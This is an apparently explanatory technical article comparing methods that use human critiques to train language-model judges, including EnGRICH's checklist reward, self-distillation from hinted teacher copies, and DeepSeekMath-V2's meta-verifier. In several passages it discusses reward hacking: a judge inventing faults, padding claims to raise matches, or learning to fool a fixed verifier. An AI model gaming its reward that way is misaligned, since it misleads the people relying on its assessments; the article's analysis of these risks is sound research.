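The other component is a verifier, which compares the judge's critique with the checklist and gives each point one of three labels:

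- **Matched:** the critique makes the point completely and correctly.
- **Incorrect:** the critique contradicts the point.
- **Missing:** the critique leaves the point out, or makes it only vaguely or in part.

Both components start from the same base model as the judge. Each has its own small set of extra weights, and the original weights stay fixed. Their first training relies on Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model from Alibaba:

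1. Qwen3.7-Max turns the human comments on the 12,000 pairs into reference checklists.
2. The checklist writer learns to produce these checklists from the request and responses alone.
3. The untrained judge writes critiques of the same pairs, and Qwen3.7-Max labels each checklist point as matched, missing or incorrect.
4. The verifier learns to reproduce those labels.

After that, Qwen3.7-Max is not used in training. While the judge trains, the verifier stays fixed and the checklist writer keeps learning. The finished judge works without the verifier or the checklist writer.

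### Keypoint-F1

The three labels give a score called Keypoint-F1. With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect:

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Take the invented Moon landing pair again, in which Response A has the right date and 45 words, and Response B has the wrong year and 80 words. The checklist and critique might look like this:

| Checklist point | What the judge writes | Label |
|---|---|---|
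| A gives the correct date | A has the date right | Matched |
| A keeps to the 50-word limit | Nothing about A's length | Missing |
| B puts the landing in 1968 | B gives the wrong year, 1968 | Matched |
| B exceeds the 50-word limit | B is 80 words long, well over the limit | Matched |
| B does not name the astronauts | B names all three astronauts | Incorrect |

With three matched points, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.667. If the judge had left out the astronauts, the score would have been 6/8, or 0.75. A false statement about a checklist point therefore lowers the score more than omitting the point does, unless the critique matches no points and the score is 0 either way.

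Claims about anything outside the checklist don't affect the score. This avoids a problem with RM-NLHF, in which a judge can lose its bonus by making valid points that the annotator left out. But it also means a judge can invent a fault without penalty, as long as no checklist point contradicts it. It could also add claims to raise the chance that some will match, much as the judge trained by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba did when their reward measured only recall. The EnGRICH judge does not seem to have learned to do this in its single pass through the data, since its assessments were about as long as those of the other judges.

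The judge's reward is:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the choice is wrong
- 1 + 0.5 × Keypoint-F1 if the choice is right

The critique in the table would earn 1.33 if the judge picked Response A. A right choice always earns at least one point more than a wrong one, no matter how good the wrong choice's critique is.

Li and colleagues use GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward differences affects the size of the advantages. Suppose four rollouts all end in the correct choice, two with a Keypoint-F1 of 0.8 and two with 0.4. Their rewards are 1.4, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.2, and their advantages are +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the advantages +1 and −1. A verifier mistake therefore affects training less here than a marking mistake does in RM-NLHF, but good marking also has less effect.

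### A guided retry when every rollout is wrong

If the judge chooses the wrong answer in all eight rollouts for a pair, every reward is 0 and it normally learns nothing from that pair. EnGRICH gives it one more attempt. The trainer picks one of the eight rollouts at random and shows the judge the critique from it, without the choice, along with the checklist and the verifier's labels. The judge is also warned that a model produced the points and instructed to check them against the responses. It then writes a new critique and chooses again.

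The trainer doesn't show the judge the preference label or tell it that its earlier choice was wrong. There are only two responses, so a judge told that it had chosen wrongly could switch to the other one and make up reasons for it. With the label hidden, the judge has to base its choice on the responses and the checklist.

If the new choice is right, the new assessment replaces the old one in the group. With a Keypoint-F1 of 0.667, its reward is 1.33, which raises the group's average to 0.167. The new assessment then has an advantage of +1.17, and each of the other seven has −0.17. If the new choice is wrong, the group is unchanged and provides no training signal.

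The judge won't have a checklist in use, so the trainer computes the update as if the judge had written the new assessment from the request and responses alone. This also makes it hard for the judge to learn to switch its answer whenever it is asked to retry, because the update never trains it on the retry prompt.

The successful retry influences the update less than its large advantage suggests. Because the judge wrote it with extra information, the usual probability ratio r does not reflect how it was generated, so the researchers replace r with r / (r + 0.1). At their reported settings, with one update per batch, this gives the retry's tokens about a twelfth of the weight of an ordinary rollout with the same advantage. The seven wrong assessments keep their full weight, so most of the update in such a group pushes the judge away from them rather than towards the new critique.

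A retry can also succeed by luck, because the trainer accepts any correctly formatted assessment with the right choice, even if its critique is no better than the old one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful retry doesn't prove better use of evidence, and that a ninth attempt without the checklist might sometimes work as well. They did not test this, so the benefit of the checklist itself is unknown. The label is probably doubtful for some of the pairs on which all eight rollouts disagree with it, and retrying those pairs would train the judge to defend a mistake.

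### Training the checklist writer without human critiques

Label-only pairs have no reference checklist to imitate, so the researchers reward a checklist when it separates critiques that led to the right choice from those that led to the wrong one.

For each such pair, the writer produces four checklists, and the verifier marks the judge's eight critiques against every one of them. A checklist's reward is the average, over all combinations of one right and one wrong critique, of

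log σ(q_right − q_wrong),

where q is a critique's Keypoint-F1 under that checklist and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. If a checklist gives the right critique 0.8 and the wrong one 0.4, its reward is −0.51. If it gives both the same score, its reward is −0.69, and if it reverses the first two scores, −0.91. GRPO then makes the better checklists more probable. Only the first of the four checklists affects the judge's reward and the retry.

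For the Moon pair, "B puts the landing in 1968" would probably do well, because critiques that favor A are more likely to mention that error. "Both responses are in clear English" would do badly because it fits either choice. If all eight verdicts are correct, or all are wrong, a label-only pair provides no training signal for the checklist writer.

The weakness of this reward is that it doesn't depend on whether a point is true. Suppose A is the correct choice and the critiques that choose it tend to call it more detailed. A checklist that includes A's greater detail would then separate right from wrong critiques very well, even if A is the less detailed response. Training on label-only data therefore partly teaches the checklist writer to judge the responses itself and select points that favor the one it judges better.

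Continued training on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques is supposed to limit such drift. During this training, a checklist must also rank critiques whose choices are equally correct in the same order as the reference checklist does. To test whether this worked, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 check the points written for 100 pairs from HelpSteer3 and 100 from RM-Bench. A checklist passed only if every point was correct. Checklists passed more often after the extra training, so the writer does not seem to have drifted toward writing false points. But the test does not detect omissions, so a checklist with a single true but trivial point would pass.

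### The earlier critique rewards on the same base models

Li and colleagues trained judges from two base models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. In RC-GRPO, the credit for a right choice depends on how many separate human reasons the judge lists and how early it lists them. Imitation trains the judge to reproduce the human critiques and choices directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the judge to prefer its own correct assessments to its incorrect ones.

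| Training | Pairs available | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitation | 12,000 | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| DPO | 60,000 | 65.83 | 66.86 |
| Outcome reward | 60,000 | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.22 | 70.32 |

Neither earlier critique reward clearly beat outcome reward. The differences were all under one point and could be due to chance. EnGRICH gained 3.3 points on Qwen and 2.9 on Gemma, and it beat outcome reward on all seven benchmarks with both models.

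The gain was slightly larger on the six benchmarks other than HelpSteer3, at 3.5 and 3.0 points, so it doesn't come from the repeated pairs in HelpSteer3. With Qwen, it was largest on HREF (6.4 points), which tests agreement with human preferences between responses, and on a set of writing comparisons (5.1 points). It was smallest on RM-Bench (1.3 points).

Training the Qwen judge to imitate the human critiques made it worse than it was with no training. A short comment explaining one preference evidently isn't a good example of how a judge should reason, even if it contains useful information.

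The new method's three-point lead on two different base models is unlikely to be pure luck, but it isn't enough to dismiss the earlier methods. The new method's developers ran all the comparisons and report one result per setting. Researchers usually know their own method best and tune it most carefully, so an independent group might find a smaller lead.

RC-GRPO could also train only on the pairs with human critiques, so in one pass through the data it had roughly a fifth as many updates as outcome reward. It still came within 0.1 points of outcome reward on Qwen. This may count in its favour, but the researchers did not test that by training a judge with outcome reward on the same 12,000 pairs.

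When Wang and colleagues at Qwen tested the method on equal data, it beat outcome reward by four to six points on average. Their judges had 14 and 30 billion parameters, while the new comparison used the smaller Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning switched off. A critique reward may help more when the judge can check the details that people mention.

The training algorithm also differs. Both earlier methods originally divided advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the new comparison omits that step for all the reinforcement-learning methods. If all the rollouts choose correctly and half of them earn an RM-NLHF bonus of 0.5, their advantages are ±0.25 instead of ±1, so the bonus has much less influence. This might explain part of the gap between RM-NLHF's gain here and the 1.9 points in its own paper. It can't explain why EnGRICH did better, since EnGRICH's critique scores are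 scaled down in the same way.

Unlike outcome reward, EnGRICH also relied on a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, to write the reference checklists and supply the verifier's training labels. Its judge may therefore have learned indirectly from a stronger model, as the judges trained with R-Align did.

The absolute results are good but not exceptional. UniRRM-14B, a public judge that other researchers trained on different data, averages 71.15 on the same benchmarks, slightly above the larger EnGRICH judge.

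### Removing parts of the method

The researchers also trained judges with parts of EnGRICH switched off. The figures are averages over the same seven benchmarks:

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.22 | 70.32 |
| No guided retry | 68.26 | 69.29 |
| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 66.94 | 68.15 |
| Keypoint-F1 and retry only on pairs with human critiques | 67.19 | 67.36 |
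| Checklist writer fixed after its first training | 66.24 | 66.68 |
| Outcome reward only | 65.93 | 67.44 |

The guided retry adds about one point, mostly from RewardBench 2, where removing it lowers the score by more than four points with both models. An item there counts as correct only if the judge prefers the best response to each of three others, so one wrong comparison makes the whole item incorrect. Keypoint-F1 adds a little over two points.

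The fixed checklist writer has learned from all 12,000 human critiques, by way of Qwen3.7-Max, and supplies checklists for all 60,000 pairs. Yet the Gemma judge trained with it does worse than with outcome reward alone, and the Qwen judge does only 0.3 points better. The checklists become useful only after the writer trains further alongside the judge. Four fifths of the pairs in that training have no human critiques, so the writer's reward on them depends entirely on preference labels.

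Li and colleagues interpret this as generalisation, with the writer applying the annotators' criteria to new kinds of requests. That is plausible, because the writer was first trained on HelpSteer3 and then had to write checklists for safety questions and fiction. Much of the gain may instead come from the labels themselves, which the writer converts into more detailed feedback for the judge. The ablation can't separate these explanations, because the further training also used the human reference checklists on the remaining fifth.

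Applying Keypoint-F1 and the retry only to pairs with human critiques gave a 1.3-point gain over outcome reward on Qwen and no gain on Gemma. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reported harm from a similar mix of rewards, but that harm did not appear here, perhaps because the critique score has less weight.

### From zero to 12,000 human critiques

To measure the value of the human critiques more directly, the researchers trained judges with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 of them. Every training set kept all 60,000 pairs and their labels, so pairs whose critiques were withheld had only labels. Benchmark accuracy, the quality of the judge's critiques and the correctness of the checklists all improved with more human critiques. Some of the improvement appeared even with few critiques, which is encouraging for anyone who can't afford to collect many.

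The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the human critiques. Without them, the checklist writer and the verifier also got no initial training from Qwen3.7-Max and started as copies of the base model. Each additional human critique therefore also added a checklist from a strong model. A better control would have Qwen3.7-Max write checklists for the same 12,000 pairs without seeing the human comments. If those checklists worked equally well, most of the improvement would be due to the strong model.

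The verifier's labels agreed with GPT-5.5's about as well with few human critiques as with many, and Li and colleagues suggest that the base model might be able to verify critiques without special training. Checking whether a critique makes a given point is evidently much easier than deciding which points matter.

That may also explain why the researchers could leave the verifier fixed, although a fixed MetaRM became less accurate during RM-NLHF's training. But they tested the verifier on critiques from a separate judge trained with outcome reward, so the test doesn't show whether the EnGRICH judge, after hundreds of updates against this verifier, had learned to write critiques that fool it. They warn that a fixed verifier does not rule out reward hacking.

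### Agreement with human reasons

GPT-5.5 also compared the judges' critiques with the human comments on the HelpSteer3 validation pairs, matching the judge's claims to the human reasons one to one, as in RationaleRM. The agreement score is

F1 = 2M / (a + h),

where M is the total of the matching scores, a the number of claims and h the number of human reasons. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only pairs on which all the judges chose correctly.

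EnGRICH had the highest agreement of the methods compared, but it scored only 19.36 out of 100 with Gemma and 18.18 with Qwen. If a person gives four reasons and the judge makes eight claims, a score of 19.36 means a little more than one full match. So even when the judge and the annotators prefer the same response, they mostly give different reasons.

HelpSteer3 comments are short, while the judge can make any number of claims, and every extra claim lowers F1 even if it is true. The low score therefore doesn't mean that four fifths of the judge's claims are wrong. A more lenient measure from RM-NLHF covers only the decisive points. By that measure, 17.1 percent of the Gemma judge's correct choices and 28.1 percent of the Qwen judge's came with a flawed critique. So the Gemma judge usually finds the main reason for a preference, but its full critique still differs greatly from what a person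 would write.

Removing Keypoint-F1 from the reward lowered agreement on Gemma from 19.36 to 14.96 and raised the share of flawed critiques from 17.1 to 25.8 percent. Both measures use HelpSteer3 validation pairs, many of which also appear in the dataset's training set, so some of the improvement from Keypoint-F1 could come from memorization.

Another test measured whether the critiques help to improve answers. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, each wrote eight answers to math and programming problems and to difficult chatbot requests. A judge picked the best two and wrote a critique, which the model that wrote the answers used to write a final version. EnGRICH led to larger improvements than the other judges. Unlike in the corresponding RM-NLHF test, the editor was no stronger than the model that wrote the answers, so it is less likely to have solved the problems by itself. But each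 judge also picked its own two answers, so EnGRICH's advantage could come from better selection as well as better critiques.

Most of this evidence depends on two language models. Qwen3.7-Max built the reference checklists, and GPT-5.5 graded the checklists, the verifier and the critiques. If both models favor the same kinds of reasons, a judge could score well by giving those reasons, whether or not people agree that they are good. The main accuracy results don't depend on GPT-5.5, because they compare the judge's choices with existing benchmark labels.

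### Policies trained with the four judges

Finally, Li and colleagues used their Gemma judges to train a policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. For each HelpSteer3 request, the policy wrote eight answers, and the judge ranked them in a double-elimination tournament. The best answer earned a reward of 1, the worst 0, and the others something in between according to rank. After 100 training steps with each judge, the policies scored:

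| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward | RC-GRPO | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.84 | 83.73 | 83.55 | 84.10 | 87.06 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 39.63 | 40.54 | 40.21 | 40.43 | 42.80 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 15.24 | 19.19 | 18.87 | 19.74 | 21.43 |

IFEval is the most informative of the three because software checks the answers, for instance by counting words, so the result doesn't depend on judgment by a language model. The policies trained with the other three judges became slightly worse on IFEval, while the one trained with EnGRICH improved by 2.2 points. It finished 3.3 points ahead of the policy trained with the outcome-reward judge, or 18 of the benchmark's 541 prompts. It also led that policy by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for answer length, and by 2.2 on creative writing.

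RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF again scored close to outcome reward, which is consistent with their results on the judge benchmarks. The policies differed only in the judge used to train them, but each result comes from a single run, and the policy has only four billion parameters.

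## Using the human's reason as a hint to a teacher copy of the judge

RM-NLHF, RationaleRM and EnGRICH all use a human comment to grade the judge's critique, so they depend on a language model that grades well. Hong and colleagues skip the grading and give the comment as a hint to a teacher copy of the judge. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns from a copy of itself whose main advantage is the extra text in its prompt.

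Judges trained this way beat outcome-reward judges at tasks such as comparing chat answers, where the verdict depends heavily on how the judge weighs different criteria. But plain self-distillation gave no overall gain with the larger of two models. Excluding 70 percent of the tokens in each assessment from training raised that model's average score to about two points above outcome reward.

### Learning from a hinted copy

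Training on one pair of responses works like this:

1. The judge reads the request and both responses, writes an assessment and makes a choice.
2. The teacher receives the same prompt plus the human reason, which is one or two sentences long.
3. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the judge's assessment and, at every position, gives a probability for each possible next token.
4. The trainer moves the judge's probabilities towards the teacher's.

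Take the invented Moon landing pair again, with the comment "B gets the date wrong and ignores the word limit." Suppose the judge has written "What matters most here is", and only three words could come next:

| Next word | Judge | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| clarity | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| accuracy | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| brevity | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two columns are. With p for the judge's probabilities and q for the teacher's, it is

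KL = Σ p log₂(p/q) = 0.5 log₂(10) + 0.25 log₂(0.278) + 0.25 log₂(5) ≈ 1.78 bits.

The KL divergence would be 0 if the columns were identical. The training loss is its average over all positions in the assessment. Training reduces this loss by changing only the judge's probabilities, because a teacher trained to match the judge would learn to ignore the comment. The teacher still changes slowly, because the trainer mixes 1 percent of the judge's current weights into the teacher's at each update.

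The loss comes from earlier work on programming and science questions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) showed that it amounts to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage, log(q/p), for every possible next token. In the example, "accuracy" gets +1.85, "brevity" −2.32 and "clarity" −3.32. Outcome reward would give every token in the assessment the same advantage, even punctuation.

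This signal can be precise. In one of their examples, a model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the user replied, "Don't include n." With that reply in its prompt, the same model gave lower probabilities to only a few tokens of its original answer, around the mistake.

Self-distillation also provides a signal when every rollout ends in the same choice, a case where outcome reward teaches the judge nothing. It needs no marking model, and computing the teacher's probabilities is much faster than generating text. But it needs a comment for every training pair, so it can't use label-only data.

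The loss doesn't include the human label either. The judge can still learn which response people preferred, because HelpSteer3's comments often begin with that verdict. So the hint often contains both a label and a reason, and its effect could come from either.

### Choosing a criterion and applying it

Hong and colleagues divide judging into choosing the criteria and applying them. On objective tasks such as mathematics, the criterion is obvious and the verdict depends on careful checking. On subjective tasks, two judges can check equally carefully and still disagree because one cares most about accuracy and the other about readability. For example, a judge of the Moon pair could notice the wrong year but still choose B because a fuller account matters more to them.

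To see where the human reason makes a difference, the researchers analysed 102 assessments by an untrained judge with 30 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 marked the passages in which the judge named and defined its criteria. These passages contained 16.7 percent of the tokens but accounted for 44.4 percent of the loss, about four times as much per token as the rest. The names of the criteria alone were 0.4 percent of the tokens and accounted for 11.1 percent of the loss.

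So the comment changes the teacher's predictions most in the passages where the judge decides what to look for. That doesn't prove the changes are useful, and more than half of the loss comes from other passages.

A later experiment gives better evidence that hints help with choosing criteria. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that lists criteria, compares the responses on each one, and then makes an overall choice. They used self-distillation to teach it which criteria to list, using criteria written by a large Qwen model as the hint. To teach it to apply the criteria, they added a reward for agreeing with a separate model that was given only one criterion at a time.

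They then tested judges on HelpSteer3 validation pairs, using references based on human comments. All four versions in this table also trained with outcome reward:

| Added to outcome reward | Criteria match the human ones | Correct on matched criteria | Correct overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.43 | 54.28 | 74.93 |
| Self-distillation | 32.47 | 56.45 | 75.56 |
| Reward for applying criteria | 28.76 | 63.37 | 76.15 |
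| Both | 35.25 | 65.75 | 76.68 |

Self-distillation mainly improved how the judge chose criteria, while the extra reward mainly improved how it applied them. This supports the distinction between choosing and applying criteria, although the gains in overall accuracy were small. The hints also came from a model rather than people, and the official validation pairs overlap with HelpSteer3's training data.

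### Sharpening, spreading and the mask

The comment can make the teacher either more or less certain than the judge about the next word. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

In the Moon example, the judge's entropy is 1.50 bits and the teacher's is 0.57. The entropy shift is the judge's entropy minus the teacher's, here +0.93. Hong and colleagues call a large positive shift context sharpening, because the comment concentrates the teacher's probabilities on fewer words.

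Now suppose the judge gave "clarity" a probability of 0.90 and the other two words 0.05 each, while the teacher gave "clarity" 0.20 and the other two 0.40 each. The entropy rises from 0.57 bits for the judge to 1.52 bits for the teacher, a shift of −0.95. This is context spreading, in which the comment moves probability to words the judge had given little.

In real assessments, the human's reason can make the teacher more certain than the judge or less certain. In one assessment, the annotator had written that a response "correctly includes" something. The judge was undecided between several criteria, while the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 97 percent. In a story-writing task, the annotator had stressed factually verifiable details. The judge gave "Originality" 83 percent, while the teacher spread its probability over alternatives that included "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

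The researchers also used an embedding model to measure how similar the teacher's criteria were to those in the human comment. At 87 sharpening positions, the teacher's top criterion had an average similarity of 0.713 with the comment on the same pair and 0.647 with a comment on another pair. At 71 spreading positions, the averages over ten candidate criteria were 0.646 and 0.610. Both differences are statistically reliable, so the comment's content matters. The differences are small, probably because criteria such as accuracy and clarity suit many pairs.

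Hong and colleagues suspected that sharpening was the less useful signal, so they masked the 70 percent of positions in each assessment with the highest entropy shift and trained only on the rest. The mask removes the sharpening positions and most of those where the teacher's uncertainty hardly changes.

They compared the mask with five other ways of keeping 30 percent of the positions. The figures are averages of the overall scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2:

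| Positions used for training | 4B judge | 30B judge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.70 | 80.17 |
| Lowest entropy shift (the mask) | 79.04 | 82.50 |
| Highest entropy shift | 78.35 | 79.23 |
| Largest shift in either direction | 77.73 | 79.73 |
| Random | 77.80 | 79.55 |
| Judge most uncertain | 77.53 | 79.57 |
| Teacher most uncertain | 77.50 | 78.61 |

The mask did best with both judges. Its gain can't come just from training on fewer tokens, because training on randomly selected tokens didn't help the larger judge and barely changed the smaller one.

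The researchers interpret sharpening as encouraging the judge to memorise a particular wording, and spreading as helping it understand the criterion behind that wording. Their experiments didn't measure memorisation or understanding. The closest evidence is that the masked 30B judge used a wider range of criteria than the one trained on every position. Its criteria formed between 4 and 26 more groups, depending on how similar criteria had to be to count as one group. However, a judge that uses more criteria doesn't necessarily understand them better.

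Two results fit the interpretation poorly. The 4B model did better when trained only on the positions with the most sharpening than when trained on all of them. Dropping only the 30 percent of positions with the highest shift raised the 30B judge's average by 0.5 points and lowered the 4B judge's by 0.2, but it should have brought most of the benefit if sharpening were the main problem. Most of the 30B gain came from increasing the mask from 50 to 70 percent, which mainly removes positions that contribute little to the loss.

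Spreading may be useful for a simpler reason. When the teacher's confidence comes only from reading the comment, the judge has no good basis for the same confidence. But the judge can learn, without any comment, to be less quick to settle on "clarity". The experiments don't test this idea either.

### Results on subjective and objective tasks

The main comparison used a cleaned version of HelpSteer3 without the duplicates, and the judges were tested on two benchmarks from outside that dataset. The last column gives the masked 4B judge's lead over the 4B judge trained with outcome reward.

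| Test | Outcome reward, 30B | Plain self-distillation, 30B | Masked, 30B | Masked lead, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: chat | 74.07 | 76.74 | 80.53 | +9.04 |
| RM-Bench: code | 79.68 | 76.56 | 80.07 | +2.05 |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 95.59 | 94.45 | 95.63 | +0.09 |
| RM-Bench: safety | 93.78 | 94.26 | 94.81 | +0.02 |
| RewardBench 2: factuality | 71.79 | 78.53 | 79.16 | +8.00 |
| RewardBench 2: focus | 80.00 | 86.26 | 85.66 | +2.02 |
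| RewardBench 2: mathematics | 87.43 | 81.42 | 84.15 | −2.19 |
| RewardBench 2: precise instructions | 42.50 | 40.62 | 48.75 | +1.88 |
| RewardBench 2: safety | 92.44 | 87.33 | 88.44 | −  |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 | +2.90 |

The 4B lead missing from the RewardBench 2 safety row is +5.33.

Plain self-distillation made the 30B judge better at chat, factuality and focus (recognising good, relevant answers to ordinary requests) but worse at code, mathematics and RewardBench 2 safety. Its average score was almost the same as with outcome reward. With the mask, the judge kept most of the gains and recovered many of the losses.

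Hong and colleagues conclude that self-distillation is better for subjective tasks and that outcome reward remains competitive on objective ones. The chat results support this well, with the masked judges leading by 6.5 and 9.0 points. But the line between subjective and objective tasks is unclear. The researchers count factuality as subjective because the judge has to put accuracy above persuasive presentation, although facts can be checked. Whether a response follows precise instructions is also easy to check, yet the masked 30B judge gained 6.3 points on that task.

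The masked 30B judge lost 3.3 points on RewardBench 2's mathematics items, or six of 183. It also lost 4.0 points on the benchmark's safety items, which the researchers don't discuss. Since the 4B judge gained on the same safety items, it isn't clear whether self-distillation harms judgments about safety.

The overall lead is probably real, because it appears with both models. Its size is uncertain because the paper reports only one training run per setting, and the self-distilled judges used a learning rate five times as high as the outcome-reward judges. The researchers compared mask sizes on the same two benchmarks they used for the main results. If they chose 70 percent because it scored best there, the masked figures are slightly too favourable.

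The researchers also tested the 30B judges on creative writing. For each request, another model wrote eight responses, and a judge picked one through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winner with a reference response. Winners picked by the outcome-reward judge beat the reference 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.2 percent for the judge trained with plain self-distillation and 63.2 percent for the one trained with the mask.

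Most of the improvement on this test came from self-distillation, unlike in the benchmark averages. That makes sense for a subjective task. However, the test relied on one language model's preferences, and the researchers didn't train any policies with the judges, so it shows only that the judge is better at selecting responses.

### Longer rubrics written by a model

A human reason is short and sometimes vague, so a more detailed hint might work better. To find out, Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a rubric, a list of criteria, for every training pair. The rubrics averaged 2,062 characters, nearly eight times the length of the human reasons. The 4B judges trained with each kind of hint scored:

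| Training | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 81.92 | 70.35 | 76.14 |
| Rubric, all positions | 84.14 | 67.08 | 75.61 |
| Rubric, masked | 84.61 | 70.69 | 77.65 |
| Human reason, all positions | 83.66 | 71.74 | 77.70 |
| Human reason, masked | 84.72 | 73.36 | 79.04 |

The mask helped with both kinds of hint, and the short human reasons did better overall than the rubrics. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because people name what decided their preference, while the rubrics add criteria that had little to do with it. The result is encouraging for human comments, since a much stronger model wrote the rubrics.

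The whole advantage comes from RewardBench 2, though, and who wrote the hints was not the only difference. The rubrics were far longer, and only the judges trained with them were instructed to write a ranked rubric before comparing the responses. A fairer test would have Claude write a reason of one or two sentences and keep the instructions the same.

### When hints harm reasoning

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on comments that identify the decisive criterion. They trained only models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, so that the judges would be efficient to run. Their method doesn't address the damage that self-distillation can do to models that reason at length.

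Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) investigated that damage in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* When they showed a reasoning model the full solution to a mathematics problem, its average answer shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 183 per answer to 9. A model trained to match such a teacher learned to sound confident without being shown the solution, and its accuracy on competition problems fell by about 40 percent. Penalising expressions of doubt during ordinary GRPO also reduced accuracy, though by less, so losing these expressions seems to be part of the cause.

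The harm depends on the model and the hint. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that all five reasoning models they trained with full solutions got worse, by up to a relative 17 percent. Hints containing only the final answer did less damage, and two models without long reasoning improved slightly. The judge experiments therefore probably avoided the worst of the harm because of the models they used. The mask might help reasoning judges too, because it removes positions where a hint makes the teacher more certain, but Hong and colleagues didn't test it on them.

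Even a short human reason often reveals the preferred response. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, argues that hints become riskier the more they presuppose the solution, because the model may memorise that solution. By that standard, a comment that only names a fault should be safer than one that begins with the verdict.

Self-distillation can also work without using the hint. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on mathematics using a teacher that saw the correct solution, the solution to a different problem, or no solution. The resulting models scored 65.0, 65.1 and 65.3 percent respectively, compared with 63.1 before training, so the correct solution gave no measurable benefit. In programming, self-distillation improved results on the training problems but lowered all three tested models'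 accuracy on new problems, while GRPO raised it.

Those experiments covered tasks with checkable answers, and the self-distilled judges improved on unfamiliar benchmarks. But Hong and colleagues swapped comments between pairs only when analysing the teacher's predictions. They didn't train a judge with swapped comments, or with a hint that showed only which response people preferred, so it is uncertain how much of the judges' improvement comes from the reasons people gave.

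## Grading mathematical proofs by checking whether the reported errors are real

Most of the methods so far start from comments that people wrote about an answer. People can also supervise a judge by reading the critique it writes and checking whether the reported faults are real. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used this approach to train a judge of mathematical proofs. Checking final answers is not enough to grade proofs, because many proofs have no final answer and even a correct one can follow from faulty reasoning.

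The judge's error reports became more reliable, at least by the measure used in its training, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

### Expert scores for proofs

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads and other competitions that ask for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample on three levels:

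- **1:** complete and rigorous, with every step justified
- **0.5:** sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details
- **0:** fatal errors or severe gaps

The judge reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and gives a score. In the first stage of training, its reward is

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

s′ is the judge's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the output contains a critique and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

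An outcome reward checks only the score, so a judge can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and making up the error. With only three possible scores, judges also often get the right one by chance.

### Adding a check on the reported faults

For the second stage, experts rated the judge's critiques, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. A critique gets 0 if all the faults it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the faults are real but the critique is inaccurately worded in places or gives a score that doesn't fit them. Otherwise it gets 1.

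Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. Its rating of a critique, R_meta, then became a critique reward in the judge's training:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n. The proof factorises the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), notes that one of three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, and concludes that the product is a multiple of 6. It never mentions that at least one of the three is even. An expert gives it 0.5 for the omission. Four rollouts from the judge might look like this:

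| Rollout | Faults reported | Score | First-stage reward | Second-stage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The proof doesn't show that the product is even | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The factorisation fails for negative n | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Both of these | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The factorisation holds for every n, so the fault reported in the second rollout is not real. In the first stage, this rollout gets the same reward as the one that reports the real gap. Under standard GRPO, the first-stage advantages are +0.58 for the first three rollouts and −1.73 for the last. In the second stage, they are +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, so the update discourages the second rollout most strongly.

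The last rollout gets an R_meta of 1 although it missed the gap. The rating rules treat a critique that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the score reward penalises a missed error.

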